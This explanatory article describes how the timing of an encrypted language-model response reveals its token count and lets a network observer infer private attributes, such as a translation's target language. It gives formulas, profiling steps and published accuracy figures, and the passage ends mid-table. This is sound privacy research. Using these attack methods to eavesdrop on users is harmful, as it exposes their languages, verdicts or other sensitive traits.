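# Output token count as a side channel: what the response time of a language model reveals about its answer

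## What can an observer learn from an encrypted answer without reading it?

The output token count side channel lets an observer infer something private about a language model's answer from the time the model took to write it. A language model writes in small units called tokens, one after another and at a fairly steady pace, so a longer response time means more tokens. Encryption hides the words of the answer but not the response time. If a translation service needs twice as many tokens for one language as for another, or a classifier explains one verdict at greater length than another, an observer can guess the language or the verdict just by timing the connection.

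Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) first described this leak in *Time Will Tell*. Newer models have since replaced the ones they studied, but the leak arises because language models generate text token by token, and the systems of late 2026 still do.

### What encryption leaves in view

A side channel leaks information through a by-product of a computation, such as its duration, rather than through its output. In the classic cases, which McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recount in *Whisper Leak*, attackers recovered secret keys from the power consumption or electromagnetic emissions of cryptographic hardware. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, distinguishes three families of side-channel attacks on chatbots. Inference timing attacks use the time a model takes to generate a response, for example to count the response's tokens. Cache timing attacks detect whether the service has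 already processed the beginning of a prompt, because it then answers faster. Keylogging attacks reconstruct text from packet sizes.

Traffic between a user and a chatbot normally travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. The record protocol then cuts the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current text of the standard, lists confidentiality among the protocol's goals, meaning that only the two endpoints can see the data, but states that TLS does not hide the data's length.

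The length of an encrypted record is the length of its content, plus any padding, plus one byte that marks the type of content, plus a small addition from the encryption algorithm. Without padding, everything except the content is constant, and McDonald and Bar Or write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

With the common cipher AES-GCM the algorithm adds 16 bytes, so 400 bytes of plaintext become 417 encrypted bytes, and anyone can subtract the 17 again. (The plaintext includes whatever the server wraps around the answer, such as web headers, but an attacker can measure the wrapping on requests of their own. If the server compresses the answer before encrypting it, the visible size is the compressed one.)

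The TLS standard lets a sender pad records with zeros, which the receiver removes after decryption. Padding is optional, and Rescorla leaves when and how much to pad outside the specification. Padding also does not hide when a packet leaves the server. The developers of GnuTLS, a free TLS library, warn in its manual that padding cannot completely hide the length of the data, because an application may still leak it through its processing time. These leaks are not flaws in the cryptography, since TLS protects the content of a conversation and Rescorla makes applications responsible for leaks in the layers above it. An outsider can still see the size, direction and time of each packet.

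### A precedent from encrypted phone calls

The sizes of encrypted packets can reveal a lot about their contents. In *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic* (2007), Wright, Ballard and colleagues tried to identify the language spoken in an internet phone call without decrypting it. Telephony software compresses speech in short frames. Speex, the compression format they studied, typically sends one frame every 20 milliseconds. In its variable-rate mode, it uses more bits for sounds that are hard to encode, such as vowels, than for easy ones, such as "s" or "f". The standard encryption for such calls did not change packet lengths. Packet length therefore depended on the sound, and since languages use sounds in different proportions, the mix of packet lengths differed between languages.

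Wright and colleagues' classifier counted every run of three consecutive packet lengths in a call (55, 86 and 60 bytes, say). It used recordings of native speakers to build a table of frequencies for each of 21 languages, then assigned each new call to the language with the closest table. It did far better than guessing, though its accuracy varied widely between languages. They saw the result as a reason to compress speech to a fixed length or pad every packet to a common size.

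This worked only because the language affected the bit rate and the bit rate affected the packet length. The attack on language models works the same way, with token count in place of bit rate and response time in place of packet length.

### Tokens and the time they take

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers build this vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words and many words from languages that were scarce in the sample remain split into several. Two texts with the same number of letters can therefore have quite different token counts.

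The model generates its answer one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), picks one, and adds it to the sequence. It then repeats this step, so in this basic scheme it can't generate a token until it has generated the one before. The output token count, N, is the number of tokens the model generates for one response, including any that the user never sees, such as the hidden reasoning that some models write before the visible answer.

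Operators of these systems divide the work into two stages, which Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, define as follows. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. In decode it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, reusing stored intermediate results so that it does not have to recompute the earlier text at each step. A delay belongs to each stage. The time to first token runs from sending the request to the first generated token, and covers mostly waiting in the queue and prefill. The time per output token is the average delay for each further token during decode. The total response time T is the time to first token plus all the later gaps, and if the gaps are roughly equal this comes to

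T ≈ (time to first token) + (N − 1) × (time per output token)

Suppose the first token takes 0.3 seconds and each further token takes 0.02 seconds. An answer of 51 tokens takes 1.3 seconds, and one of 101 tokens takes 2.3 seconds. An observer who measures a response time of 1.8 seconds can therefore infer that the answer contained about 76 tokens. Over a network, the observer must first subtract the travel time of the packets.

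The calculation depends on a steady time per token. Zhang and colleagues note that the work per token grows mildly as the answer gets longer, but they treat it as nearly constant. The next section examines how constant it is when measured. They also treat prefill as a negligible part of the total, which is reasonable for a short prompt and an answer of a few sentences. This is less safe for a long document and a one-word answer, because the work of prefill grows with the prompt while decode generates very few tokens.

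A service can stream tokens as the model generates them, which is why a chatbot's text appears bit by bit, or it can send the finished answer all at once. According to OpenAI's documentation on *streaming responses*, programs that call its models receive the whole answer at once by default but can request streaming. An observer of a streamed answer may be able to count the tokens as they pass, and can also study the packets one by one, as McDonald and Bar Or do to find the topic of a conversation. If the answer isn't streamed, an observer sees only its total length and total time. Most earlier attacks on encrypted answers needed streaming, but the attack by Zhang and colleagues needs only the total time.

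### From a private attribute to a delay

An observer can use the response time to infer a private attribute of the request or the answer, such as the target language of a translation, because the attribute affects the output token count and the token count affects the response time. Nothing leaks through this channel unless both effects are present.

Probability notation makes the point exact. Write a for the attribute, n for the token count and t for the measured time, and assume that the attribute affects the time only through the count. An observer who has seen t should then believe in each possible a in proportion to

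P(a) × Σₙ P(n | a) × P(t | n)

where the sum runs over all possible counts. P(a) is what the observer believed beforehand. P(n | a) describes how many tokens answers with attribute a tend to have, and P(t | n) how long n tokens tend to take. If P(n | a) is the same for every attribute, the sum is the same too, and the observer has learned nothing. The same happens if P(t | n) does not depend on n.

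Timing reveals nothing if the token count is the same for every answer or if the response time doesn't depend on the count. A classifier that replies with a bare "yes" or "no", one token each, produces no difference in count for an attacker to measure. A service that holds every answer until ten seconds have passed hides the count, even if it varies widely between classes. Because timing reveals the attribute only through the count, it can never carry more information about the attribute than the exact count would. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin their experiments by giving the attacker the exact count, which sets an upper bound on what timing could achieve. They then test an attacker who can measure only the response time.

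Response time depends on token count because of how the model generates text, so the practical question for a developer is whether the count depends on the attribute. Zhang and colleagues' criterion is whether changing the attribute measurably shifts the distribution of output token counts. Their two test cases are translation and classification, but they suggest others, such as a program that checks a user's text against confidential rules and explains each violation. More violations mean a longer response, so an observer can get a hint of how many rules the text broke from the response time.

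The criterion is defined over a distribution because a single count is weak evidence. Answers with the same attribute vary in length, the ranges for different attributes overlap, and a long input tends to produce a long output whatever the attribute is. An attacker can correct for input length, which is visible despite the encryption. The overlap is harder to remove, but it helps to observe several requests that share the same attribute, as when one person translates a series of texts into the same language.

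### What the attacker sees and knows

Zhang and colleagues place the attacker on the network between the user and an application that runs a language model on a server. The attacker sees the sizes and times of encrypted packets without breaking the encryption or gaining access to the server. For each request, the attacker records the total length of the input, the total length of the output and the response time, measured from when the request is sent to when the answer arrives. The attacker tries to recover only one attribute of the answer, either the target language or the class that a classifier assigned.

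The attacker also knows the task, for example that the user is translating from English, and can use the same application as an ordinary customer. This access allows profiling, in which the attacker sends many requests whose attribute they know, because they chose it or can read the reply, and records the response lengths and times. These measurements supply P(n | a) and P(t | n) in the formula above, or cruder substitutes. The attacker then compares the victim's traffic with the profile, much as Wright and colleagues compared a call with their table for each language.

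Quite a few parties can see the necessary network traffic. McDonald and Bar Or, who assume a similar observer, name internet providers, government agencies and anyone on the same coffee-shop Wi-Fi. All of them can passively record packets without sending the victim anything noticeable. Cache timing attacks need a different position. The attacker Yan and Zhang describe is another customer of the service, who sends probing prompts and times the replies without seeing the victim's traffic.

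The threat model fits specialised services best. It assumes that the observer can use the service as a customer, which is easy because anyone can open an account with a public service. It also assumes that the observer knows the task. This is realistic when the application does only one thing, since someone connecting to a translation site is probably there to translate. It is much less realistic for a general chatbot, where the next request could be a poem or a tax question and the length of the answer could vary for many reasons unrelated to the attribute.

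For the network experiments, Zhang and colleagues add conditions that affect timing. The attacker has a connection similar to the victim's, so both see similar delays, and the model handles one request at a time, as it might on a lightly loaded server. Commercial services usually process many customers' requests together, so the speed at which one customer's tokens appear depends partly on other customers' requests.

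## How accurately does response time reveal the number of tokens?

Response time gives the token count almost exactly on a machine that handles one request at a time, but it can be a poor guide on a commercial service, because the server speeds up and slows down for reasons unrelated to the answer. If the model reasons before answering, the response time also includes many tokens that never reach the user.

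### Turning a time into a count

The previous section approximated the response time T of an N-token answer as TTFT + (N − 1) × TPOT, where TTFT is the time to first token and TPOT the average time for each further token. Solving for N gives the observer's estimate:

N ≈ 1 + (T − TTFT) / TPOT

The formula would be exact if the observer knew both delays for that particular request. A real observer has to use values from earlier measurements, and the more the server's speed has changed since then, the less accurate the estimate is.

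In an invented example, profiling shows that a server takes 0.4 seconds to produce the first token and 20 milliseconds for each further token. An answer of 60 tokens then takes 0.4 + 59 × 0.02 = 1.58 seconds and one of 90 tokens takes 2.18 seconds, so the observer can easily tell them apart. If the server gets busy and needs 40 milliseconds for each further token, the 60-token answer takes 2.76 seconds. The observer, who subtracts the first 0.4 seconds and still divides by 20 milliseconds, gets 1 + 2.36 / 0.02 = 119 tokens and mistakes a short answer for a long one.

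An error in the time to first token shifts the estimate by a fixed amount. An error of 0.1 seconds puts the count off by five tokens, whether the answer has 60 tokens or 600. This can happen when a request waits in a queue, or when the service has already processed the beginning of the prompt and skips that part of the prefill. An error in the time per output token shifts the estimate in proportion to the answer's length. If the server runs 10% slower than expected, the estimate is about 6 tokens too high for a 60-token answer and about 60 too high for a 600-token answer.

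Random jitter distorts the token estimate much less than slowdowns that affect all the gaps between tokens in an answer together. Suppose the gaps vary independently around 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5. Over 59 gaps the deviations largely cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √59 × 5 ≈ 38 milliseconds, or about two tokens.

If the profile consists of response times, an attacker can compare the victim's time with it directly, without working out the token count, provided the server ran at about the same speed when both were measured. Response time doesn't have to increase linearly with token count, as long as longer answers take longer. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attack from a neighbouring graphics processor in which the attacker learns how duration maps to length from one run of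 the victim's program and applies that mapping to a new run.

### How strong the relation was in tests

Zhang and colleagues measured the relation between token count and response time in 2024. They ran three translation models (Tower, M2M100 and MBart50) and Google's general-purpose model Gemma 2 on a local machine with an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could reach only over the internet, they timed each request from sending it to receiving the response. They computed the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, between token count and time for each model. r is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

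| Model | Where it ran | r | Variance explained (r²) | Spread left over (√(1 − r²)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | local machine | 1.000 | about 100% | 3% or less |
| M2M100 | local machine | 0.990 | 98% | 14% |
| MBart50 | local machine | 0.989 | 98% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 | local machine | 0.987 | 97% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's servers | 0.370 | 14% | 93% |

The last two columns are calculated from r. The square of r is the share of the variation in token counts that a straight-line fit on response time accounts for, which is about 14% for GPT-4o. The last column expresses the same thing in tokens. If the counts in a sample had a standard deviation of 20 tokens, an observer using the best straight line would typically miss by about 3 tokens with Gemma 2 and about 19 with GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, always guessing the average would be nearly as accurate.

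Zhang and colleagues also take the high local correlations as confirmation that processing the input takes negligible time. The correlations don't quite show this, because a long prefill would leave r unchanged if it added the same delay to every response. This makes no difference to the attack, since profiling would measure a constant delay anyway.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o did so much worse because of optimisations such as speculative decoding, network congestion, or interference from other customers' requests, but they did not test these separately. GPT-4o's time per output token varied by more than a factor of two, even without extreme outliers, while network latency varied by only about 30%. This suggests that the cause lies more in the server than in the network.

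Changes in server speed can produce a correlation like 0.370 even if every answer obeys the straight-line formula perfectly. If we ignore the time to first token, T = N × TPOT. Suppose the two factors vary independently, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean for token counts and 50% for time per token. The correlation between N and T is then 0.37, because the points lie on a line of a different slope for each server speed and r is calculated across all of them. If the token counts varied by 100% of their mean on the same server, the correlation would be 0.82. A low r therefore depends partly on how similar in length the test answers were, and an attacker who knows the server's current speed can estimate token counts much more accurately than r alone would imply. A later section describes how Zhang and colleagues corrected for server load.

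### What bends the straight line

The growing context causes the mildest distortion. Every token adds an entry to the store of intermediate results that the model reuses during decode, so each step has slightly more to read. Suppose the gap between tokens starts at 20 milliseconds and grows by 0.001 milliseconds per token. After 100 tokens, the accumulated delay is 5 milliseconds, a quarter of the time needed for one token. After 5,000 tokens, it is 12.5 seconds, on top of the 100 seconds that a constant gap would give. The delay grows with the square of the length, so it is trivial for a short translation but noticeable for a very long answer. It is also predictable, so an attacker who profiles answers of similar length can allow for it.

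#### Continuous batching

Batching is less predictable because one customer's delays depend on other customers' requests. A graphics processor can generate the next token for many requests in a single step, in not much more time than it takes for one. In the simplest arrangement, the server keeps a fixed group of requests together until the longest answer is complete. A short unstreamed answer might then come back at the same time as a long one, which would hide its length.

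Continuous batching, which Zhang and colleagues trace to a 2022 serving system called Orca, updates the batch after every step, removing finished answers and adding waiting requests in their place. Each request still receives one token per step, so the number of steps it stays in the batch equals its token count. But the steps vary in duration. They take longer when the batch is large, and they may stall while the server reads a new request's prompt. For the observer, the time per token therefore changes without warning, as in the worked example.

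Zhang and colleagues expect the leak to remain strong under continuous batching, because the answer's duration still tracks the number of steps. For the open models this is a prediction, since their own servers handled one request at a time. The different sources of delay are still hard to separate. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examined encrypted traffic from ten downloadable models and found that the category of the prompt affected response timing even within a single model. Its measurements could not separate the time spent generating tokens from the effects of the serving software and of splitting the answer into packets.

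#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding attacks a more basic assumption, that each step of the large model produces one token. The method relies on the fact that a model can check several proposed tokens in parallel, although it can't normally write several in parallel. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes a round as follows:

1. A small, fast "draft" model proposes the next k tokens.
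2. The large model computes, in one pass, its own probabilities at all k positions.
3. Going from left to right, the system accepts proposals until one fails the test, and discards the rest.
4. The large model supplies a replacement for the failed token. If all k proposals passed, it adds one extra token.

In standard speculative decoding, the system accepts a token y proposed by the draft model with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)), where p is the large model's probability and q the draft model's. The chance that the draft model proposes y and the system accepts it is therefore min(p(y), q(y)). After a rejection, the system draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(y) − q(y)), which brings the total probability of y to p(y). The text thus has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, a result that *ParallelSpec* (2024) credits to Leviathan and colleagues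 (2023). Speculative decoding therefore changes how long the answer takes but not the distribution of its token count.

Each round yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens. If every proposal has the same chance α of passing, the average is 1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ, because a proposal counts only if all the earlier ones in the round passed. With k = 4 and α = 0.8, a round yields 3.4 tokens on average, and a 60-token answer takes about 18 rounds. With α = 0.6, a round yields 2.3 tokens on average, and the same answer takes about 26 rounds. An observer who had calibrated on the easier text (α = 0.8) would estimate the length of the harder one (α = 0.6) at about 87 tokens.

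Zhang and colleagues expect response time to remain roughly linear in the number of tokens. This is plausible for long answers of a similar kind, since fast and slow rounds average out. It is less plausible when the attacker compares different kinds of text, because the draft model will guess boilerplate more easily than unusual phrasing and may do better in some languages than in others.

That dependence could also help an attacker. The previous section argued that timing can never reveal more than the exact count, assuming that the private attribute affects the time only through the count. With speculative decoding, two answers of equal length can take different times because one is more predictable, so the time may reveal something that the count does not. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) classes this as a separate leak, and attackers can exploit it more directly when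 a service streams its answers, as a later section explains.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide this text or show only a summary of it, but they bill for it, as Hoque, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Token Inflation* (2026). The model generates the hidden tokens one at a time in the same way as the visible ones, so they take time too. If H is the number of hidden tokens and V the number of visible ones, the response time becomes

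T ≈ TTFT + (H + V − 1) × TPOT

If a model does no hidden reasoning, the length of the encrypted answer and the response time both depend on the number of visible tokens, V. Hidden reasoning adds H tokens that increase the response time but not the length of the answer, so the two can be completely unrelated.

Researchers who want to check providers' bills have collected figures on the size of H. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths question for which OpenAI's o4-mini produced 2,624 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 326-token answer, 2,950 tokens in total. At 20 milliseconds per token, the reasoning would take 52 seconds and the answer less than 7. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden tokens often outnumbered visible ones by more than ten to one across several reasoning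 models and sets of questions.

Newer models show the same pattern. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) analysed 151 benchmark runs in *The Reasoning Tax* and found that reasoning often accounted for most of the cost. That cost includes reading the prompt, so reasoning's share of the generated tokens must be at least as high as its share of the cost.

These are mostly benchmark problems in maths, science and programming, and other work can need less reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a model assessing 22 human rights cases used on average 1,700 to 3,500 hidden tokens, depending on the prompt, and wrote 1,000 to 1,300 visible ones. The number of hidden tokens also varies by model. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, some supposedly reasoning-capable models returned no hidden tokens, while others returned many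 thousands. Some answers in that study consisted of a single number after several hundred hidden tokens.

Nearly all the figures for commercial models depend on the providers' own reports. Hoque and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could inflate its count of hidden tokens by an average of 1,469% and still pass the checks that Sun and colleagues proposed. They did not show that any provider does this. Models whose reasoning is open, such as DeepSeek-R1, also generate far more tokens for reasoning than for the answer.

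#### What an observer can still measure

Hidden reasoning makes the visible token count much harder to recover from timing. In the o4-mini example, misjudging the server's speed by 10% would shift the estimate by 295 tokens, almost as many as the visible answer contains. If a classifier used 30 more words to explain one verdict than another, ordinary variation in the length of its reasoning could easily hide the difference.

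The hidden count becomes easier to estimate because it makes up most of the total. If the answer isn't streamed, an observer can estimate V from the length of the encrypted text and subtract it from the total. If the answer is streamed, the delay before the first visible text is the time to first token plus the time for the hidden tokens, unless the service sends a summary of the reasoning in the meantime. In both cases, timing provides information that the lengths of the texts don't. Wang and colleagues tried to predict hidden counts without timing. Their best method, which used the full text of the question and answer, came within 33% of the true count about 64% of the time in the example they highlight, while none of the alternatives reached 50%. One of those alternatives used only the lengths of the question and answer, which is roughly what a network observer would have without timing.

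Attackers can use their own requests to calibrate response time against token count, since some providers tell customers how many hidden tokens they used. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that OpenAI's and Google's interfaces reported this number for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic's did not for Claude. A total that includes the hidden tokens is enough for calibration.

### Does the length of the reasoning depend on anything private?

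A classifier that replies only "yes" or "no", one of the safe cases from the previous section, is less safe if it uses hidden reasoning before it answers. Both replies have the same number of visible tokens, but the response time may vary with the input or the verdict.

A model can generate many more tokens than its visible answer contains. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) gave models 25 multiple-choice questions from an international school test in 43 languages, five times each, and required a uniform answer format. GPT-5.1 produced about 11 tokens per answer with reasoning switched off and about 690 at high reasoning effort.

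The number of output tokens varied with the question's difficulty, subject and language. Averaged over all effort settings, GPT-5.1 used 49 tokens on the easiest questions and 475 on the hardest, and 372 on maths but 96 on reading comprehension. Anthropic's Claude models varied much less with difficulty, from 292 tokens on the easiest questions to 415 on the hardest, but they were more sensitive to language than GPT-5.1. Across the 43 languages, the correlation between the number of tokens in the question and in the output was 0.950 for Claude and 0.334 for GPT-5.1. Part of this may come from the tokenizer, which splits some languages into more pieces than others, but Claude didn't always reason in the language of the question, and did some of its reasoning on Kazakh questions in Russian.

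Reasoning length can also depend on social content. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words into categories. In one condition, they told the model to file men's names under "career" and women's under "family", then gave it a name to sort. In the other, they reversed the instruction. The final answers were only one or two tokens long, but OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction ran against the stereotype. The difference was smaller but in the same direction for DeepSeek-R1, and often reversed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

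Lee and Lai express the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. This can be used to estimate how often an observer with exact token counts could guess the condition correctly from a single answer. If the token counts in both conditions follow bell curves of equal width, the best guess is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For o3-mini, nine of the ten tests showed a significant effect, with d between 0.53 and 1.26, so the observer would be right 60% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For DeepSeek-R1, the weakest significant effect was 0.12, which corresponds to 52%. A single request reveals little, though several of the same kind would improve the odds.

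Lee and Lai found that refusals used significantly more tokens than ordinary answers in o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Attacks that assume a refusal is short, such as the attack from a neighbouring graphics processor, may therefore be unreliable, because a model may reason at length before it produces a brief refusal.

Reasoning length tracks some properties of an answer less closely. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared reasoning length with correctness on three tests of social bias and found correlations between −0.15 and −0.23. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, but length accounted for only about 2% to 5% of the variation in correctness.

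The researchers in these experiments counted tokens and did not carry out timing attacks. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which an observer infers a private attribute from the time a model spends on hidden reasoning. Such an observer would also have to account for changes in server speed. Even the 53% difference that Lee and Lai measured in o3-mini is smaller than the twofold variation in time per token that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

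## How does the token count give away the language of a translation?

The token count helps reveal the target language of a translation because the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues identified the target language with about 80% precision after observing 50 requests from one user. The length of the encrypted text alone, which an observer can see without timing the response, gives about 70% precision, and the token count adds roughly 12 percentage points.

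Zhang and colleagues chose translation because people mostly translate into their own language, which correlates with their ethnicity and nationality. They argue that European data protection law therefore requires a translation service to protect the target language.

### Why the same sentence needs different numbers of tokens

Researchers compare token counts across languages using parallel texts, which contain the same sentences in many languages. A language's premium is the number of tokens in its version divided by the number in the English version. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured premiums on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences translated by people into 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Italian needed 1.6 times as many tokens as English, Bulgarian 2.6 times, Arabic 3 times and Shan, a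 language of Myanmar, 15 times. Premiums varied less with tokenizers designed for many languages. The tokenizer of M2M100, a model that Zhang and colleagues later attacked, had premiums of 1.25 for Italian and 1.29 for Arabic, but still 4.63 for Shan.

One reason is that a tokenizer's vocabulary has limited space, and a language that makes up little of the training sample gets few entries in it. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested this by training tokenizers that differed only in how much of their sample was French rather than English. The French premium fell from about 1.8 with no French in the sample to 1.17 when a quarter of the sample was French.

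A large vocabulary doesn't help a language that gets a small share of it. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and DeepSeek V3 splits it into eight, although both vocabularies have about 128,000 entries. Related languages also share tokens. Petrov and colleagues give the example of "hotel", which is spelled the same in English, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch, while a token for the Korean word is useful only in Korean.

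Word structure matters too. Finnish expresses with word endings much of what English expresses with separate words, so its words are longer and each form is rarer. Averaged over six tokenizers, Ovcharov found 1.2 tokens per word in English, 1.5 in Spanish and French, 2.3 in Polish and 3.0 in Finnish. (These figures overstate the cost of Finnish, which needs fewer words to say the same thing.)

The third cause is the way computers store letters. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic one, and three or more for the characters of most Indian and East Asian scripts, as *MYTE* (2024) explains. Many tokenizers start from bytes, so they need several tokens for a character that has no token of its own. GPT-4's tokenizer needed three tokens for most of the Chinese characters used in Japanese. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic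 letters, so comparing the two shows the effect of script within a single language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that the same Serbian sentences took about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3.

Bytes also matter to the attack directly, because an observer sees the length of the encrypted text in bytes. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) splits a language's size in bytes into the number of characters it needs and the number of bytes per character. The two can offset each other. In Petrov and colleagues' figures, Chinese needs 0.34 times as many characters as English, but at three bytes each they come to 0.93 times as many bytes. Russian needs 1.09 times as many characters as English and 1.98 times as many bytes.

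### Premiums on current tokenizers

The gaps have narrowed since 2023, but unevenly. Serval measured tokenizers in use in September 2026 on a parallel set of 1,997 news sentences. These are some of the premiums over English:

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5 family) | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
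| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

OpenAI made one of the largest improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, while *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. Some languages still need far more tokens than English. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found a median ratio of 1.88 for African languages with GPT-5's tokenizer, with 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara written in the N'Ko script. Somide also treats these ratios as multipliers of generation time, so GPT-5 should take about seven times as long to write an answer in Amharic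 as the same answer in English.

An attacker can't reuse a profile from one model on another. Relative to English, Hindi needs almost three times as many tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer as with OpenAI's. Token counts also differ for English, where the tokenizer of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models split Serval's sentences into 84,000 tokens and the others split them into 52,000 to 54,000.

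### How the attack works

Zhang and colleagues compute two numbers for each request:

token density = bytes of output / number of output tokens

output-input byte ratio = bytes of output / bytes of input

Neither the byte ratio nor the density depends much on the length of the text, so the attacker can compare a user's single-sentence translations with a profile made from paragraphs. Together, the two numbers hold all the information in the three measurements except length. Tokens per input byte, for example, is the byte ratio divided by the density.

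Suppose an English text has B bytes and n tokens, and its translation has r times as many bytes and p times as many tokens, where p is the premium. The translation's density is then rB/(pn) bytes per token, which is r/p times the density of the English. A language stands out if r, p, or both are unusual.

In the profiling phase, the attacker asks the service to translate the same 1,000 sentences into every candidate language and records the density and byte ratio of each reply. For each language, the attacker fits one bell curve to the densities and another to the byte ratios, then combines them into a two-dimensional Gaussian model. On a chart of density against byte ratio, each language's replies form a cloud of points, and the model describes the cloud's centre and spread.

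In the attack phase, the user sends between 1 and 50 requests, all with the same source and target language. The attacker builds a second model from these and looks for the profile that most resembles it, using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For distributions p and q it is

D = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

This is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For two Gaussian distributions with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ (which describe their spread), it becomes

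D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln( det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂) )

where Σ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term measures the distance between the centres relative to the spread. The second is positive when the clouds differ in size or shape, even if they have the same centre. A single request has no spread, so the attacker would have to assume one.

#### An example with invented profiles

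Suppose the service offers three target languages, with these average profiles:

| Language | Token density | Byte ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| B | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.50 |

In every language, the density has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the byte ratio has one of 0.1, and the two vary independently. A user sends a 200-byte text and gets back a 246-byte translation, which the model generated in 85 tokens. The density is 246/85 = 2.9 and the byte ratio is 246/200 = 1.23. Suppose the user's other requests average the same values, with the same spread as the profiles. The second term of the formula is then zero, and the first is the sum, over the two features, of the squared difference divided by 8σ².

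- For A, the distance is 0.1²/0.72 + 0.03²/0.08 = 0.014 + 0.011 = 0.025.
- For B, it is 0.5²/0.72 + 0.03²/0.08 = 0.347 + 0.011 = 0.358.
- For C, it is 0.1²/0.72 + 0.27²/0.08 = 0.014 + 0.911 = 0.925.

The attacker picks A. A would tie with B at 0.011 on the byte ratio alone, and with C at 0.014 on density alone.

### Results with exact token counts

Zhang and colleagues attacked the same three translation models that they timed. M2M100 and MBart50 date from 2020 and have vocabularies built for many languages. Tower, from 2024, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with further training on ten languages, and keeps Llama 2's English-centred vocabulary. In the main test the source language was English, the attacker saw 50 requests and knew the exact token counts. Guessing at random would succeed 11% of the time on Tower, which had nine possible target languages, and 8% on the other two, which had twelve.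 The attack averaged 82.5% on Tower, 77.3% on M2M100 and 80.6% on MBart50. (A later section covers the same attack with measured times.)

The averages hide large differences between languages. The table below gives each language's results, calculated from the timed results and the differences that Zhang and colleagues list next to them, and its approximate position on the attacker's chart. The byte and density columns are relative to English and come from Petrov and colleagues' measurements on human translations. The densities for Tower use the original LLaMA tokenizer, which Llama 2 kept.

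| Language | Bytes | Density, Tower | Success, Tower | Density, M2M100 | Success, M2M100 | Success, MBart50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.93 | 0.47 | 100% | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| Korean | 1.20 | 0.38 | 100% | 0.99 | 59.7% | 76.4% |
| Russian | 1.98 | 1.21 | 100% | 1.62 | 100% | 100% |
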